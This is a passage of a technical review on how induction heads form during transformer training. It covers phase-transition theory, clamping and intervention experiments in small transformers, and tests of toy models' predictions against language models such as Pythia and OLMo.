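This has a minimum near zero until *P* reaches about 0.18σ²*L*², again leaving out the factor for *V*. The strong minimum becomes the deeper one at a much smaller *P*, about ½σ²*L*(ln *L*)². With *L* = 1,000, these values of *P* are about 184,000σ² and 24,000σ². A network that starts with even attention could therefore miss the better solution until it has nearly eight times the critical amount of data, unless noise or large steps move it out of the minimum near zero. Lavie and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that running training forever and then removing the noise can give a different result from removing the noise first.

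### Does the jump come without warning?

Lavie and colleagues describe the onset of copying in softmax attention as "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". In linear attention, by contrast, they find that growing fluctuations give warning of the first transition, and copying then develops gradually. If they are right, developers who monitor a model for new abilities could have no chance to prepare for some of them.

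The claim is too strong even within the theory. The weak minimum isn't quite fixed, since attention to the preceding token rises from about 4% to 6% before the jump. This drift becomes very small for long sequences, but another possible signal remains. If training stays in the weak minimum until that minimum disappears, the minimum flattens first, and fluctuations should grow as they do before a second-order transition. The theory also gives a formula for the critical amount of data, so someone who knew the relevant settings could calculate the onset in advance. A first-order transition only rules out predicting the jump by extending a smooth trend in the order parameter.

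A more serious limitation is that the theory varies the amount of data, whereas people who monitor a model usually track it over training time. Each value of *P* stands for a separate network, trained until it has settled. In language-model training, data seen and training time grow together, but the network never settles before more text arrives. The gradient-flow models describe this situation better. In them, *p*, *m* and *o* all grow before most of the loss has fallen, so someone who could measure them could anticipate the transition.

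*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for transitions over training time. It draws its theory from Rubin and colleagues' work on grokking, in which two solutions exchange stability. But a sudden change during training doesn't establish such an exchange, because the three-parameter models also change suddenly while following a single path down the loss, with no second minimum.

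The task also differs from language modelling in ways that could change the kind of transition. Lavie and colleagues reward the head directly for naming the preceding token, whereas in the induction circuit the reward for a larger *p* depends on *m* and *o*. With a causal mask, early positions would have only a few tokens to choose from and could attend to the right one at a much smaller *p*, which might turn the jump into a more gradual rise. Lavie and colleagues call a two-layer transformer with a causal mask the natural next step, and say it remains to be seen whether the transition would be of the same kind there.

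## Interventions on subcircuits in small transformers

The gradient-flow models attribute the plateau to parts of the circuit that depend on one another. If they are right, a network given one part ready-made should learn the rest sooner. Testing this requires intervening while the network is still learning. As Barez and colleagues point out, switching off a head in a trained network shows only that the network depends on the head, not that the head's formation produced the ability.

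### Learning from two examples

The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Aaditya Singh and four co-authors. They trained transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one character as the query. The characters came from a set of 50, and each sequence randomly assigned them two of five possible labels, so the network could find the right label only in the context.

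Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network soon reached about 50% by giving the two labels in the context equal probability, which corresponds to a loss of log 2, or 0.69. It stayed there for a while before the loss fell abruptly to near zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had never seen in training, so it had learned to match and copy rather than memorise the 78,400 training sequences.

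### Fixing one part at a time

The researchers call their method clamping. Throughout training, whenever the network processes a sequence, they overwrite chosen activations (the numbers it computes along the way) with the values that a part that worked perfectly would produce. Gradient descent trains everything else as usual.

They supplied previous-token attention by fixing one first-layer head's attention on the preceding token at 1. They supplied the whole first layer by also giving the second layer clean copies of the preceding tokens to match against. They supplied the entire matching operation by fixing the second-layer head's attention on the correct label at 1. They supplied the output step by using that head's attention scores for the two labels as the network's scores for those labels and ruling out the other three labels.

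They left only one second-layer head active, because a single head was enough to produce the abrupt transition. The results were as follows:

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Copying in the first layer, matching, output | Almost unchanged |
| Whole first layer | Matching, output | Still abrupt, with a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
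| Output | First layer, matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Whole first layer and output | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decay |
| Whole first layer and matching | Output | Smooth exponential decay |

("Iterations" here probably means training sequences, since a standard run of a million sequences has only about 31,000 weight updates.)

The researchers conclude that three interacting parts cause the abrupt transition: the first layer, the matching step, and the output step, which copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated the copying as easy.

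The results held across five sets of starting weights. They fit well with the product model, in which fixing one of three factors shortens the plateau and fixing two removes it. The researchers planned the experiment using a version of that model with three vectors instead of three numbers.

The count of three is less certain. The researchers grouped the steps by refining the clamps until what remained was learned smoothly, but they report no run in which only the first layer had to learn. That layer has to attend to the preceding token and copy it, and these two steps could also interact.

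### What the nested model gets right and wrong

Reddy's formula also makes predictions for these clamps. With two pairs in the context and five labels, the output parameter *o* initially grows at a rate of 3/25, or 0.12. If the matching operation is perfect from the start, all the attention goes to the correct label, and the loss becomes

$$L=\log\left(1+4e^{-o}\right)$$

Now *o* starts growing at a rate of 0.8, and the rate only decreases from there. The loss therefore falls fastest at the beginning, with no plateau, as in the experiment.

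The formula matches the experiment less well when only previous-token attention is clamped to be perfect. When the formula is solved numerically from zero, the loss takes about 23 time units to fall by half, or about 12 if *p* is already very large. In the experiment, this clamp only moved the transition slightly earlier or later, depending on the head. The results probably differ because the formula has no separate weights for copying the preceding token, so a perfect *p* completes its first layer. In the real network, those weights still have to grow.

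With only two pairs, context dilution is mild, because an untrained first layer already gives the right item between a quarter and a half of its attention. So the formula's curve passes log 2 at nearly full speed, without a plateau. The long plateau in this task therefore probably comes mainly from learned weights that multiply each other, and much less from dilution.

In another set of runs, the researchers supplied an imperfect matching pattern. As they shifted attention from the correct label towards an even split with the wrong one, the smooth decay slowed and then turned back into a plateau followed by an abrupt fall. When they fixed all the attention on the wrong label, the decay became smooth again. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

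Such "anti-induction" heads sometimes formed without any clamp when there were only two labels, so that both appeared in every sequence. This is the case *C* = *N* in Reddy's formula, where training can also leave the saddle point with *m* and *o* both negative. This solution appears independently in one paper's formula and the other's trained network, which is good evidence for that part of the theory.

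Clamping also showed why some data delay the transition. When each step was learned on its own, adding characters slowed only matching, and adding labels slowed only the output step. The three-parameter models can't easily reproduce the effect of adding labels because they use one number for the output of all labels. A real network has to learn each label's output from the sequences that contain it, and these become rarer as the number of labels grows.

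### Why clamping differs from tracking progress

Reddy's progress measures track ordinary training. A more elaborate measure records the loss at each saved checkpoint after one part of the circuit has been made perfect. The remaining output step still seemed to form abruptly when matching was perfected this way, but it formed smoothly when matching was clamped throughout training.

The product model explains the difference because all its factors rise abruptly together during ordinary training, no matter how easy each is to learn alone. So a sharp rise in a measured part of the circuit doesn't show that the part is hard to learn.

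### Redundant heads

All eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree when trained together. In the trained network, switching off any one of the seven weaker heads had almost no effect, while switching off the strongest lowered accuracy to about 98%. Keeping only the strongest also gave about 98%. Removing one head at a time would therefore have made the seven weaker heads look useless, although together they could do nearly the whole task.

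The spare heads made training faster. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task when it was the only one active, but took longer than the full network. This fits the product model's prediction that a network learns sooner when it has more candidate heads. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network.

How fast each head learns alone doesn't fully determine the order in which heads emerge in the full network. The second head to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone. The researchers suspected that later heads specialise in correcting the mistakes of earlier ones, but their tests gave mixed results.

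The first layer was also more complicated than in the toy models. Three of its heads attended to the preceding token, and two of these each served several induction heads. The other five first-layer heads contributed to what the second layer copied. Switching off those five while preserving the second layer's attention pattern reduced accuracy to 34%. This probably explains why forcing all eight first-layer heads to attend to the preceding token severely slowed learning.

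### Hidden progress during the plateau

A network can change steadily inside while its loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this in a transformer with one attention layer and one head. The model read 16 numbers and had to output the first number, followed by the sum, modulo 17, of each neighbouring pair. The layer used linear attention, so softmax could not have caused the plateau, although the plateau was longer with softmax.

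The network quickly learned a partial solution, copying the first number correctly, but it mostly repeated itself in the other outputs. Within about 50 training steps, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one, and its internal vectors at different positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction).

Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. Over the whole of training, that share rose from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss fell. Someone who knew the right attention pattern could therefore have anticipated the transition.

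To test whether attention controlled the timing, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying by 10 from the start made the network learn faster and greatly reduced the repetition. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

They then fixed parts of the network at their values from a finished run and retrained the rest from random weights. The plateau disappeared when they fixed the token vectors and attention, but remained when they fixed either the feed-forward layer or the token vectors and output weights.

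This asymmetry counts against a product model with interchangeable factors, in which any ready-made factor should help. However, a trained feed-forward layer may help only if its input is in the format it was trained on, and a newly initialised attention layer still has to learn to produce that format. The experiment shows that ready-made attention is enough to remove the plateau, but the failure of the other parts is harder to interpret.

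The other tasks in the paper had different partial solutions. When a two-layer transformer had to reorder a list according to given instructions, it first copied the right items in the wrong order. Copying or reversing a list produced only a very short plateau. In those tasks the right position is always the same, so the network doesn't need an induction circuit to find it.

In 2026, Baherwani and colleagues tried a related intervention on Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. For each prompt, they found the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right answer and inserted its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint. Replacing the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. The model needed both a previous-token head and a copying head to continue a repeated sequence.

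The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready before the model could do the task. It may not have been ready for long, since the saved checkpoints were mostly 1,000 training steps apart. The researchers also replaced the patterns only when running the earlier checkpoint, not while training it further, so they did not measure how much sooner the model would have learned the task.

### Smooth accuracy with abrupt changes underneath

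The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a harder labelling task. Each sequence showed four items labelled by one of three fixed rules, followed by another item whose label the network had to predict. The network had to work out the rule because it usually could not copy the answer from the sequence.

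With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps:

| Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | The query alone, with a label stored in the weights |
| About 75% | The query and the labels in the context, but not which item has which label |
| 100% | The complete item–label pairs |

In the last stage, the first layer copies each item into its label's position, as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

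The middle stage works by elimination. Suppose there are only two rules, *K* items with *K* different labels, and no item that has the same label under both rules. The network can narrow the query's label down to two candidates from memory. If one of them appears in the context, it must belong to another item, so the other candidate is right. With four examples, the expected accuracy simplifies to

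$$\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1}$$

The formula gives an accuracy of 79% for 8 items, 63% for 16 and 56% for 32. When Minegishi and colleagues trained the network with a mask that left only this partial circuit available, the measured accuracies matched the formula almost exactly. The formula also explains why the network skipped the middle stage when there were many items, because the partial circuit then added almost nothing to its accuracy.

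With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head settled on using the query alone, while the other developed into the complete circuit. The second head still changed abruptly around step 30,000, when it briefly showed the attention pattern of the middle stage, but the accuracy curve did not show this change.

A smooth accuracy curve therefore doesn't show that the circuits formed gradually. Extra heads don't always smooth the curve, since the eight-head network in the clamping experiments still improved abruptly. All the heads in that network were learning the same solution, whereas the heads here could contribute different partial solutions at the same time. This explanation is based on watching the heads during training. Minegishi and colleagues did not clamp one head to see whether the other would then jump.

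### A strategy that both helps and competes

Partial solutions and induction circuits can also share parts. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reuses the task with two labelled characters, but with 12,800 kinds of character, each with a permanent label, so the network can either read the label from the context or memorise it.

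The network first learned to read the label from the context, and later lost this ability. In the hybrid strategy that replaced it, the network had memorised which label belonged to each character, but could use this knowledge only if the label also appeared somewhere in the context.

The second layer did almost the same thing in both strategies, attending to a label and copying it to the output. The change was in the first layer, whose heads switched from attending to the preceding token to attending to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the fully trained second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved as they had without the swap, except during the initial flat stretch. When they froze the first layer, the strategy stopped changing.

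They then gave every sequence new labels, so that only in-context learning could work. This made in-context learning harder, and the network got stuck on a long plateau. But it learned quickly if they gave it the second layer and output weights from the earlier run.

Those weights came from a network that had once learned in context, so they might have kept traces of an induction circuit. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues took second layers from a network trained only on data that required the hybrid strategy. These also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into training. Layers taken earlier were presumably not developed enough, and those taken later had probably become too specialised.

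The hybrid strategy also competes with in-context learning. When the researchers trained that same network on the mixed data starting from a late checkpoint, in-context learning never appeared. When they started from early checkpoints, it appeared and then faded.

They summarised this in a small model with four learned vectors. Reducing each vector to a single number with target 1 gives

$$L=\big((1-abc)^2+\mu\big)(1-dbc)^2+\alpha\,a^2d^2$$

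In this formula, *a* is the first layer's contribution to in-context learning and *d* is its contribution to the hybrid strategy. Both strategies need *b* and *c*, which represent the shared second layer. The α term penalises the network for using *a* and *d* together. Training eventually leads to the hybrid strategy because the loss is zero when that strategy is perfect and *a* is zero, but is still μ when in-context learning is perfect and *d* is zero.

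In the full model, *a*, *b* and *c* have 20 entries each and *d* has 160, which makes *d* slower to learn. With μ and α both set to 0.1, the simulation first learned the in-context strategy and later lost it, as the transformer did.

The shared factors help because both strategies push *b* and *c* upwards. In the single-number version, if everything starts at the same small value, adding the hybrid strategy shortens the wait by nearly 40%. The transformer seems to have benefited more. This may be because a single attention layer can learn the hybrid strategy, so the second layer may start improving before the first layer is useful.

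In the model, setting μ to zero also removes the hybrid's final advantage, so in-context learning should persist. In the original task, the example in the context and the query were usually different drawings of the same character, so matching them was imperfect. To test this prediction, Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, and in-context learning persisted. A 12-layer transformer also showed no sign of losing it. This is stronger support for the model than reproducing the original curve, because the researchers had chosen the model's terms to produce that curve.

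A partial solution can both help and hinder the induction circuit, depending on how far it has developed. The hybrid strategy trains the second layer in a way the circuit can use, but shifts the first layer's attention away from the preceding token.

### Changing the data during training

Another kind of experiment changes how much the network learns from repeated patterns, without modifying the network itself. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave extra weight to tokens that continue a repeated pattern, but only during short windows of training. Induction heads formed faster when the extra weight was applied from steps 4,000 to 4,500 or from 5,000 to 5,500. Applying it early in training delayed them or prevented them from forming.

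In the simple toy models, a stronger copying signal shortens the wait, so these models don't predict this early harm. By the researchers' measure, learning from one such token at that stage interfered with learning from others, so the timing of useful data can matter as well as the amount.

*Patterning* (2026) describes a similar experiment that runs throughout training. In one condition, the researchers removed strong repeated patterns from the training signal, and in others they gave these patterns two or four times the usual weight. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that reweighting tokens in this way sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. Such experiments show that the training signal controls the timing, but they can't identify which part of the circuit was delaying the rest.

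### What a ready-made part cannot show

A clamped component that works perfectly may still differ from the one training would have produced. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* first tried clamping the first layer by copying in finished weights. The second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a run with the same starting weights than if they came from a different run. All the finished first layers worked, but they stored the copied tokens in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer had to learn which directions to read.

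Clamping activations avoids some of this problem but also makes the task easier. The first-layer clamp kept the copied tokens separate from the rest of the residual stream, whereas a real second layer has to disentangle the two. The output clamp turned attention scores directly into predictions, which removed the second layer's softmax from that path. These simplifications could account for part of the faster learning.

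A large speed-up also doesn't prove that the supplied part was the main cause of the delay. In the product model with three equal factors starting at 0.01, fixing any one of them removes about 96% of the wait. Researchers who each fixed a different factor could therefore identify three different "bottlenecks", even though the delay comes from the interaction of all three factors. To show that one part matters more, researchers have to compare clamps on several parts, as both the clamping study and Gopalani and Hu did.

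Clamping a finished part of one circuit also fixes in advance which circuit the network will build. A three-layer transformer can build several different induction circuits, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines how the starting weights determine which one forms.

In larger models, the circuit keeps changing after it forms. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines models of about a billion parameters, comparing the induction heads present when the ability first appeared with those in the finished model. Of the heads found in either group, only about a third were in both. In one model, OLMoE, the two most selective heads at formation lost almost all their selectivity by the end of training. A clamp based on the finished circuit would supply heads that had little to do with the original transition.

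The same distinction matters for choosing training data. The experiments in *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) suggest that a finished checkpoint helps locate a working circuit, but that the examples that speed up the circuit's formation are those selected using a checkpoint saved while it is forming.

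## Do the models predict what language models do in training?

Researchers have mostly tested the toy models on tasks designed for them. In a language model, the induction circuit forms among dozens or hundreds of heads, on text where many other skills also improve prediction, and usually with an optimiser that the toy models' equations leave out. Researchers have measured enough about language models to check several of the toy models' main predictions.

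### Does copying have to wait for two parts?

The toy models trace the delay to parts that have to fit together across two layers. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that a previous-token head was no longer necessary. In an ordinary transformer, the key at a position depends only on what the residual stream holds there. In their "smeared key" version, each head mixes this key with the key from the position before:

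$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head has one trainable number, α, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" before any attention takes place, so a single layer can match and copy.

One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do. Models with two or more layers developed it earlier in training than usual when their keys were smeared. Both results fit the toy models. Smearing supplies an undiluted copy of the preceding token, much as clamping the whole first layer did in the small transformers trained on handwritten characters. Clamping also shortened the delay in those transformers.

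The one-layer result also counts against a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raised. The transition might mark the point at which a model first learns to pass information between layers, and induction heads might be only one of the mechanisms this makes possible. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to pass information to, yet it gained in-context learning once its keys were smeared.

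The experiment can't show why the missing part causes a delay, because a ready-made first layer would help whether the cause was a product of small weights or a signal diluted by the context. Smearing also changes every head in the model, including those unrelated to copying. The researchers rate this evidence as weak for large models, where the change made less difference.

### An equation for the timing

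Aoyama and colleagues looked for a formula that predicts when induction heads form from the training settings alone. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the first joint as the emergence time. With *B* sequences per update and *C* tokens per sequence, the number of updates before emergence is

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 575{,}000$$

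Doubling the batch size *B* cuts the number of updates *U* by 23%, and doubling the context length *C* cuts it by 35%. Both changes increase the number of tokens, *UBC*, which is proportional to *B*^0.63 *C*^0.38.

The fit covers 35 models. Twenty-nine are GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 or 350 million parameters, each trained on up to a billion tokens. The other six are Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained with the same batch size and context length. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the equation to four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on the split. They also report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed emergence times in tokens. That figure overstates the accuracy because both values contain *B* times *C*, which varies about 4,000-fold between models.

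For six settings, they trained the model with three random seeds. The table compares the average emergence time with the equation's prediction:

| Batch size × context length | Updates, predicted | Updates, observed | Tokens, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 × 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 × 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 × 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 94 million |
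| 128 × 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 × 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

The equation is off by up to 40%, which is more than differences between seeds can explain. The observed times deviate from a power law. The number of updates falls by a factor of 3 when the context grows from 64 to 256 tokens, by a factor of 2.1 when it grows from 256 to 1,024, and by a factor of only 1.1 when it doubles again. The last two rows are less precise because the saved checkpoints are 100 million tokens apart in that part of training.

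The batch-size term tests the assumption, shared by all the gradient-flow models, that training averages over all possible data. Under that assumption, batch size should not affect the number of updates. In the table, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cuts the number of updates by 70%, while raising it from 128 to 512 cuts it by only 16%. This suggests that the noise-free limit is a reasonable approximation for large batches but a poor one for small ones.

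Model size had no detectable effect on the wait before the circuit forms. The product model predicts a modestly shorter wait in larger models, because they have more heads and the best one is likely to start closer to the finished circuit. The smallest GPT-2-style model has 16 heads and the largest has 384. If starting values are random, the largest of 384 is about 1.7 times the largest of 16, which with three factors would shorten the wait by about 40%. The statistical uncertainty in the fit allows a reduction of only about 20%. But larger models also have longer vectors, so each head starts with less of the pattern it needs, which may cancel the effect of having more heads.

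### Longer contexts and the *N*² law

For context length, the equation has the opposite sign from the *N*² law and from Zucchet and colleagues' recall experiments.

Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer context in ordinary text brings more tokens per update, more repetition and more distractions. The *N*² law describes only the effect of the distractions.

In the paper's web-text training data, about 1.2% of tokens complete a repeated pair when the context is 64 tokens long, compared with about 6.3% at 1,024 tokens. Each sequence is also 16 times as long, so an update with the longer context contains about 80 times as many successful repeats, but the number of updates before emergence falls only about sixfold.

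We can use the equation to remove one of the three effects by shrinking the batch as the context grows, so that each update covers the same number of tokens. *U* is then proportional to *C*^(−0.25), so longer contexts still help, but much less. This estimate is also sensitive to which settings are included in the fit. Refitting the equation on the six settings with three seeds gives exponents of −0.47 and −0.59, which would leave only *C*^(−0.12). Dilution may therefore offset some of the gain from extra repetition, as the toy models would predict, but these data can't separate the two effects.

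In one set of runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, some of the longest contexts seemed to delay emergence, which hints that the effect of context length eventually reverses. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition level off while retrieval keeps getting harder. They stress that they don't know whether retrieval difficulty caused the delay or whether the delay would occur in other settings.

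The *N*² law therefore doesn't predict the timing in language models, but these results don't show that it's wrong about dilution. A fair test would lengthen the context without changing the number of tokens per update or the number of useful repeats per sequence.

### How much repetition is enough?

If only some training sequences contain a useful repeat, the average gradient towards copying is weaker. In the gradient-flow models, this lengthens the wait and the rise by the same factor. With repeats in 40% of sequences instead of all of them, both should take 2.5 times as long.

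Aoyama and colleagues varied this share from 30% to 100% by selecting chunks of natural text, keeping the batch size and context length fixed. With fewer repeats, the prefix-matching score rose more slowly, as predicted. The start of the rise also shifted in the predicted direction, but the shift was not statistically significant, and they had only seven models. At 30%, no induction heads formed within the billion tokens of training.

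They then generated artificial text in which they could set two quantities separately. Frequency is how often a token that has already appeared in the sequence appears again. Reliability is how often it is then followed by the same token as before. In 60 models, induction heads reached a prefix-matching score of one half roughly when

$$\text{reliability}>0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.38}$$

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed when frequency was 0.1 and reliability was 0.3, but not when the two values were swapped, even though the text contained just as many successful repeats.

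The reduction in loss explains part of this. Suppose the right token would otherwise get a probability of 1%. Using repeats that are 30% reliable then lowers the loss by 0.78 nats per repeat, compared with only 0.14 nats if they are 10% reliable. Multiplying by the frequencies of the repeats gives reductions of 0.078 and 0.043 nats per token, respectively.

By this calculation, a frequency of 0.9 should make up for a reliability of 0.1, yet induction heads never formed at that reliability. A partial solution may explain why. When 90% of the tokens in the second half of a sequence have already appeared in it, a model can do much better by giving more probability to tokens from the context. If this raises the right token's starting probability to about 3%, the remaining benefit of copying falls to about 0.045 nats per token. This rough estimate fits the view that in-context unigrams can compete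 with the induction circuit.

A hard minimum would contradict the gradient-flow models, in which any positive signal eventually produces the circuit. But every model in these experiments had a limited amount of training, so some that failed to form the circuit might have formed it with more.

When the underlying process drew each token independently of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. The language models still learned to predict the repeats, and some heads raised the probability of the right token. The three-parameter models form the standard circuit from independent random tokens, so they don't explain why these language models apparently learned another method.

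### Which part comes first?

In the gradient-flow models, the parameters grow from the output side backwards (*o*, then *m*, then *p*), but first-layer attention becomes focused slightly before second-layer attention does.

Researchers usually measure attention in language models, so they can check the order in which attention patterns form more easily than the order in which parameters develop. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a small language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided its training into stages using an estimate of how the loss changes around the current weights, and examined what the model learned in each. It learned global bigrams in the first 900 steps and longer n-grams until about step 6,500. Previous-token heads formed between about steps 6,500 and 8,500, and induction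 heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

The two stages occur in the order the toy models predict, but the gap between them is larger. The previous-token stage begins about 2,000 steps before the induction stage, which is almost a quarter of the total wait. In Reddy's formula, the lead is about 2% of the wait. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses stage boundaries and the second uses the moment when attention reaches 50%. Still, a long lead would fit the suggestion that language models also use previous-token heads to predict n-grams, a benefit that the three-parameter models leave out.

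Howe's Pythia data can't show whether first-layer attention leads second-layer attention by a long or a short time. Howe measured first-layer attention at 37% at a checkpoint before the jump, but in Reddy's formula too, it passes that level while second-layer attention is still weak.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* covers larger models. It scores each head by how strongly it attends to a target position compared with other positions. The table gives the first checkpoint with at least three heads that prefer the induction target by a factor of 50, and the first with at least 30 heads that prefer the preceding token by a factor of 30:

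| Model | Relevant checkpoints (billions of tokens) | Three induction heads | Thirty previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.5, 1.1, 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 2, 10, 23, 52, 117 | 23 | 117 |
| OLMoE | 20 (the earliest), 41 | 20 | 20 |

The apparent reversal of the expected order in OLMo is weak evidence because the two milestones aren't comparable. A single previous-token head can support an induction circuit, but the OLMo date is for the thirtieth such head. In Pythia, both milestones fall between the checkpoints at 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and in OLMoE both had been reached by the earliest public checkpoint. These checkpoints are too far apart to determine the order. Even the finer set that Howe used has no checkpoint during the jump in the induction score.

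One measurement from Pythia does show early change inside a head. For the head with the strongest induction pattern at the end of training, the number of directions its outputs effectively spanned across 2,000 test sequences rose from about 3 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At 1.07 billion tokens, the head still attended to the induction target only about four times as much as to other positions. This fits the idea of hidden progress during a plateau, but heads with other functions also show high values, so the rise may not come from the output step of the circuit.

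Whether the parameters form in the predicted order remains almost untested in language models. Aoyama and colleagues provide indirect evidence. According to their fitted equations, with a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, attention starts to rise at about 2,900 updates, the heads' direct contribution to the right token starts to rise at about 3,200, and that token's average rank starts to improve at about 3,400. If the output step formed well after the matching step, predictions should lag further behind attention. The short delay suggests that the output step is at least partly ready when attention starts to rise, as the theories predict, but only a measurement of the output weights could show that it formed first.

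### Stages before copying

The Markov chain experiments predict that a network will use in-context unigrams before in-context bigrams. A much-cited result about language models looks similar but concerns different statistics. *Language Model Behavioral Phases Are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' predictions followed the frequencies of single words early in training, then those of bigrams, and later those of longer n-grams.

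These are largely global n-gram statistics, so a model can go through all these phases without using an in-context count. The phases also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which do not use standard attention, so they can't depend on the details of how attention heads form.

The result is more relevant to the theory by Wang, E and colleagues, in which a network learns a fixed rule before it learns to copy. Hoogland and colleagues' model also fits this order, since it learned bigrams and longer n-grams before it formed induction heads. This is only mild support for the theory, because we would expect almost any learner to pick up frequent word pairs early.

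Researchers looking for the stage that the Markov chain experiments predict would have to compare a language model's predictions with counts from the text it is reading. Measurements by Olsson and colleagues do limit how much such a stage could contribute. Before the transition, their models' loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the transition it kept falling beyond that point. So any partial in-context solution the models used before the transition gained little from a longer context.

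### Does special data set off the transition?

The toy models change suddenly even when the supply of data is steady. Another possible explanation is that a rare batch of unusually useful text starts the process. Chen and colleagues found that influential examples were evenly spread in small Pythia models, which counts against this explanation, and their experiments provide further evidence against it.

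They replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were emerging in the smallest model, with influential examples from other parts of training. Examples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 and from steps 1,900 to 2,000 both led to higher induction scores than randomly chosen replacements. The examples near the transition therefore had no special property that earlier or later ones lacked.

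In another run, they ignored a random 95% of the training examples throughout the window, and the induction score still rose noticeably. We would expect this from gradient flow, because removing examples at random leaves the average gradient unchanged and only makes it noisier, much like using a batch one twentieth of the size. By Aoyama and colleagues' equation, the heads would still form with such a batch but would need about three times as many updates.

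The choice of data does matter. In that run, the researchers masked examples at random. Removing the most influential examples instead, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. In both cases, the scores eventually reached similar levels, so the influential examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed, as the strength of the copying signal does in the toy models.

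In the language models with 70 and 160 million parameters, adding influential examples first lowered the induction score, then sped up its rise. The three-parameter models don't predict the initial drop, because in them a stronger signal never makes the circuit weaker.

Chen and colleagues suggest that induction heads form spontaneously once the number of training tokens passes a critical threshold. That threshold can't be a fixed number, because induction heads emerged after anywhere from 21 million to 426 million tokens in Aoyama and colleagues' runs. These results also don't confirm the critical amount of data in Lavie and colleagues' Bayesian theory, which applies to networks that have finished training on a fixed dataset. The gradient-flow models explain the same observations without a threshold, because their parameters grow throughout the plateau while attention and loss respond late.

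### Heads that do not last

In the three-parameter models, *p*, *m* and *o* grow and then stay large, so the circuit is still in place when training ends. In the three models studied in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, copying continued but many of the heads changed. The early and final circuits overlapped by about a third, and the overlap stayed between 20% and 50% when the study defined induction heads more or less strictly.

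A head can lose its typical attention pattern and still contribute to copying, so the study also switched heads off to measure their effect. In Pythia, three early induction heads later lost the pattern. Switching them off soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but switching them off at the end of training made no difference. All three had become attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever the text contains.

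In OLMoE, one of the strongest early heads lost its induction pattern completely, yet switching it off at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. By then, the head attended to earlier copies of the current token. Another head, which had done this throughout training and had never been an induction head, was just as important. Finding earlier copies is the first step in the other version of the circuit, which Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2. The mathematical models mostly leave that version out, so they may describe only part of how OLMoE copies.

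The final models answered only about 4% to 5% of this test correctly, so small differences in accuracy are unreliable. The study therefore compared each result with the effect of switching off random heads in the same layers. Each of the three language models also comes from a single training run, and another run might lose different heads or replace fewer of them.

None of the toy models describes this replacement. Most have one head for each role, so no other head could take over. The product model can include many candidates, but the one that starts ahead stays ahead. Singh and colleagues' model of competing strategies comes closest, since its first solution later gives way to another. But in that model the network stops learning from context in the original way, whereas these language models continue copying with different heads.

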